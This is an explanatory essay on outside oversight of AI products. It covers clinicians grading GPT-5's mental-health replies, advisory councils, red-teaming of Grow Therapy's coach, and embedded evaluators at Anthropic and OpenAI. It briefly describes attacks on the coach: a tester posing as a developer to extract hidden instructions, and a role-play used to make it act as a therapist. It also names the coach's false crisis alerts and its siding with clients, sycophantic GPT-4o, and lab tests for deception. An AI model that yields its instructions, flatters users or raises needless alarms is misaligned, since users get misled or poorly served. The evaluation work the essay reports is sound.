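OpenAI's Global Physician Network has nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, who between them have practised in 60 countries. In October 2025, OpenAI described an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 members of the network had helped with it by writing ideal responses to mental health prompts, rating the safety of responses from different models, or giving broader advice. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, had outside experts review its definitions, and used the guides to train and measure the model.

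Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. The table compares their results with OpenAI's automated test results and its estimates from real use.

| Type of conversation | Responses in clinicians' comparison | Fall in undesired responses since GPT-4o, by clinicians' grades | Automated test: responses that met the guides, August GPT-5 and updated GPT-5 | Estimated fall in responses that broke the guides in real use |
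|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% and 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% and 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% | 50% and 97% | 80% |

The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated test showed. For severe symptoms, the share of responses that failed the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost nine-tenths. Different baselines may explain part of the gap, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the baseline for the automated test was the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians may also have objected to responses that passed the automated test. OpenAI had trained the model on the same guides that the test used, which made a high score on it easier to achieve.

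A percentage fall also doesn't show how many undesired responses remain. If GPT-4o had given 40 undesired responses in 100 hard conversations, a fall of 39% would leave about 24. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of responses. Two people who labelled half the responses undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time, so this is well above chance but far from unanimous. Suppose that each response has a right grade and that each clinician finds it independently with probability a. Two clinicians then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

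a² + (1 − a)² = 0.74, which gives a = about 0.85

majority of three clinicians right = a³ + 3a²(1 − a) = about 94%

On these assumptions, one clinician would misgrade about 15 responses in 100, and a panel of three would misgrade about six. The panel would help less if clinicians from the same tradition shared a mistaken view. Some disagreements have no right answer. For example, one good therapist might challenge a delusion at once, while another might first ask about it. A company should therefore keep a record of disagreements and study them, because they show where its guide needs more thought.

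OpenAI promised to include emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, in its standard safety tests for later models. The launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o had shown that these tests were needed. In a later update, OpenAI tried to improve how ChatGPT recognises danger that becomes clear only over time, starting with self-harm and harm to others. ChatGPT has since moved to the GPT-6 series, so the grades from 2025 no longer describe the responses people receive. Clinicians have to repeat the grading for each new model to keep the results relevant to current users.

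### OpenAI's council on well-being

The clinicians graded responses, while a smaller group advises on the product as a whole. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes a group of researchers and health experts who meet regularly with the company to discuss how AI should behave in sensitive situations. The group began with eight members, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*, but a later copy of OpenAI's announcement names six. A company that takes credit for its advisers should also record when one leaves and whether that person had an objection.

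OpenAI consulted individual members about its parental controls before and during their release. Their advice helped the company decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seems to be in distress, and it changed the tone of those messages. This contribution was modest but practical, since a parent who receives a frightening or accusing notice may respond badly.

The council cannot veto OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," which fairly states who should answer for the product. It also means the company can launch a product even if the council unanimously objects.

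The choice of members also drew criticism. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Ars Technica found it striking that the council had no suicide prevention specialist, after a court case had linked ChatGPT to a teenager's suicide. The council helps decide how to alert the parents of a suicidal teenager, so it would seem to need such a specialist, even though OpenAI could also get advice from the crisis intervention clinicians it works with.

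### Outside help closer to clinical care

Grow Therapy uses outsiders in three of the four roles for its AI coach. Licensed therapists tried the coach before launch, and the company changed the coach's instructions after hearing their comments. An advisory committee of experts in clinical psychology, AI research and bioethics comments on the coach's development. An AI security firm attacks the coach to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming.

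The firm's tests cover self-harm, medical guidance, underage users, harassment and hate speech. Scult and colleagues describe attacks in which a tester may pose as a developer who needs to see the coach's hidden instructions, or use an imaginary scenario to make the coach act as a therapist. The firm also tests whether the coach treats harmless conversations as crises.

Scult and colleagues do not name the security firm, report what it found or give an example of the committee's advice. They describe two faults, false crisis alerts for panic and a tendency to side with clients, both of which clinicians found by reading real conversations. These faults arose in ordinary use by people who meant no harm. A company that hired only security testers would probably have missed them, because such testers look for ways to abuse a system.

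Hospitals can use outside specialists in a similar way. The invented hospital could ask a cardiologist from another city to judge 100 chest pain messages without seeing the tool's ratings. The cardiologist would have no reason to defend a tool the hospital had already bought. In real deployments, outsiders exposed the poor performance of the Epic Sepsis Model and the vulnerabilities in Doctronic's prescription system.

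A shared registry collects results from many hospitals that use the same kind of tool. The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, which compares the outputs of imaging tools with radiologists' reports. Pooling helps most with rare faults. If a tool makes a particular dangerous error once in 10,000 scans, a department that does 5,000 scans a year will see it about once every two years and may dismiss it as a one-off. Forty such departments would see it about 20 times a year, often enough to notice that every case came from the same model of scanner. Pooling cannot reveal a tool's errors if radiologists accepted them in their reports.

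An assurance laboratory tests a product on data from several health systems before a hospital buys it. This could spare a small hospital the cost of its own laboratory, but the hospital would still need a local baseline. A laboratory that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient. Joint funding by hospitals gives it a reason to find faults, because the hospitals would otherwise have to deal with them.

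### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Testers who receive a finished model shortly before release may be too late. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a company may have used a dangerous model internally long before then, and that many risks depend on the company's own controls. It proposes embedding assessors in the company, where they can examine how it trains and monitors its models.

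In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies had signed the White House accord, which calls for outside auditors.

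The table compares the three sets of terms with the most public detail. The Anthropic terms come from a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company at length, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the other two.

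| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
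| The company's power over the report | Can require redactions in defined categories, such as customer data and model architecture, but cannot veto publication | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions of non-public information, and bars results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor may disclose about limits | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

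Apollo also cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from a careless remark by one engineer, but it also gives the company some say over whether Apollo can publish evidence that perhaps only its employees know.

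The other two assessors have narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

OpenAI's terms give independent evaluators less than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers its own access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo could say so publicly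 because it had negotiated the right to describe the limits of its work.

### Terms that protect independence

METR's first results from inside Anthropic show what outside assessors can achieve when they have a right to disclose redactions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

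METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the "narrow" categories it described in October. Because of the notice, readers know to treat the conclusion with care, but they cannot check it. When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, declined to supply the missing material and accepted that its absence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

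METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version of its report that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic conceded that the speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of two. Only someone with access to both versions could have told the public that the company was less certain than its public report suggested.

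A second safeguard is financial independence, since an assessor that relies on a company for future fees has a reason to soften its findings. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of the company's models, and Transluce is accepting only computing costs, equipment and workspace from OpenAI. However, a nonprofit that works unpaid has to fund wages from elsewhere and may be unable to send enough people. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see.

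Transluce's third protection is that it can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings. This helps if the committee is willing to confront the company's executives, who would otherwise judge complaints about their own decisions. However, OpenAI approves the individual assessors in advance. Screening them for security and conflicts of interest is reasonable, but Transluce would need to tell the public if OpenAI used that power to keep out a persistent critic.

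None of this gives an assessor authority over the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and its personal ties to the industry would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank has no power to remove its examiners.

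Outside assessors' authority would be less useful without agreed methods. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies seldom make claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Without known rules like those accountants use to check a balance sheet, two competent assessors could read the same training records and disagree about whether a model is safe.

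### What embedded assessors can learn about products in use

These assessments are only indirectly relevant to chatbots that people already use. OpenAI says the first ones focus on models during training and internal use, and METR's work at Anthropic measured how much AI speeds up research. The published plans include no test of whether a chatbot recognises a heart attack, whether a crisis alert reaches a reviewer within an hour, or whether the reviewer's decision is sound.

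Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation, and it may publish results only on released models. If it found that the tests missed manipulative behaviour, OpenAI could improve them before the next launch, which would benefit people who confide in ChatGPT.

The same kind of access would be more useful to patients and consumers if a company extended it to the service itself. An assessor could draw 500 crisis alerts at random, check the response times and ask clinicians to judge the decisions. With 500 cases, a measured failure rate of 10% would have a margin of error of under three percentage points. The assessor could publish that rate without revealing any conversations or how the model works, so the company would have little justification for redacting it.

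### Ofqual's advisory group

Experts can understand a system clearly and still be unable to change it. When the pandemic stopped school exams in England in 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted grades. It relied heavily on each school's past results, so a brilliant pupil could lose a grade because earlier pupils at her school had done badly. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades. After days of protest, the government abandoned it and let pupils keep their teachers' grades where those were higher.

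Ofqual's external advisory group could comment on the algorithm's method, but it had no power to stop the regulator from using the algorithm, change how it was applied, or decide what to do about pupils it treated unfairly. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two statisticians, but they did not join because Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that the society feared would prevent them from speaking out afterwards. This left the group without independent members who could freely warn the public about the plan.

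### Whether advice changes decisions

Critics suspect that companies appoint expert panels to gain credibility. This suspicion is reasonable where the company picks the members, sets the agenda and reports the results. Ofqual's group did not prevent a failure that affected pupils across the country, and OpenAI released the GPT-4o update although some of its testers thought the model felt wrong.

Advice has changed products in other cases. Therapists' comments led Grow Therapy to revise its coach's instructions, and council members influenced the messages OpenAI sends to parents. The clinicians' work on GPT-5 probably had the largest effect, because OpenAI used it in training and testing. Outside review can also change a company's statements. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) updated its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways METR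 had anticipated.

Most of these accounts come from the companies, which have more reason to publicise advice they took than advice they refused. The accepted advice was also fairly cheap to follow. A kinder notice to parents costs almost nothing, while delaying a launch could lose a company users and revenue. Counting accepted recommendations could therefore mislead. A company that adopted the 15 easiest of a council's 20 recommendations would have an acceptance rate of 75%, even if it had refused all the important ones.

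A duty to reply to outside experts would let the public see when an organisation refuses to follow their advice. The organisation would record each recommendation, answer it in writing by a fixed date, and publish both after removing personal and security details. Advisers would need the right to say publicly that an answer had misrepresented them. The organisation should answer advice about an imminent launch before the launch, while an objection can still prevent harm.
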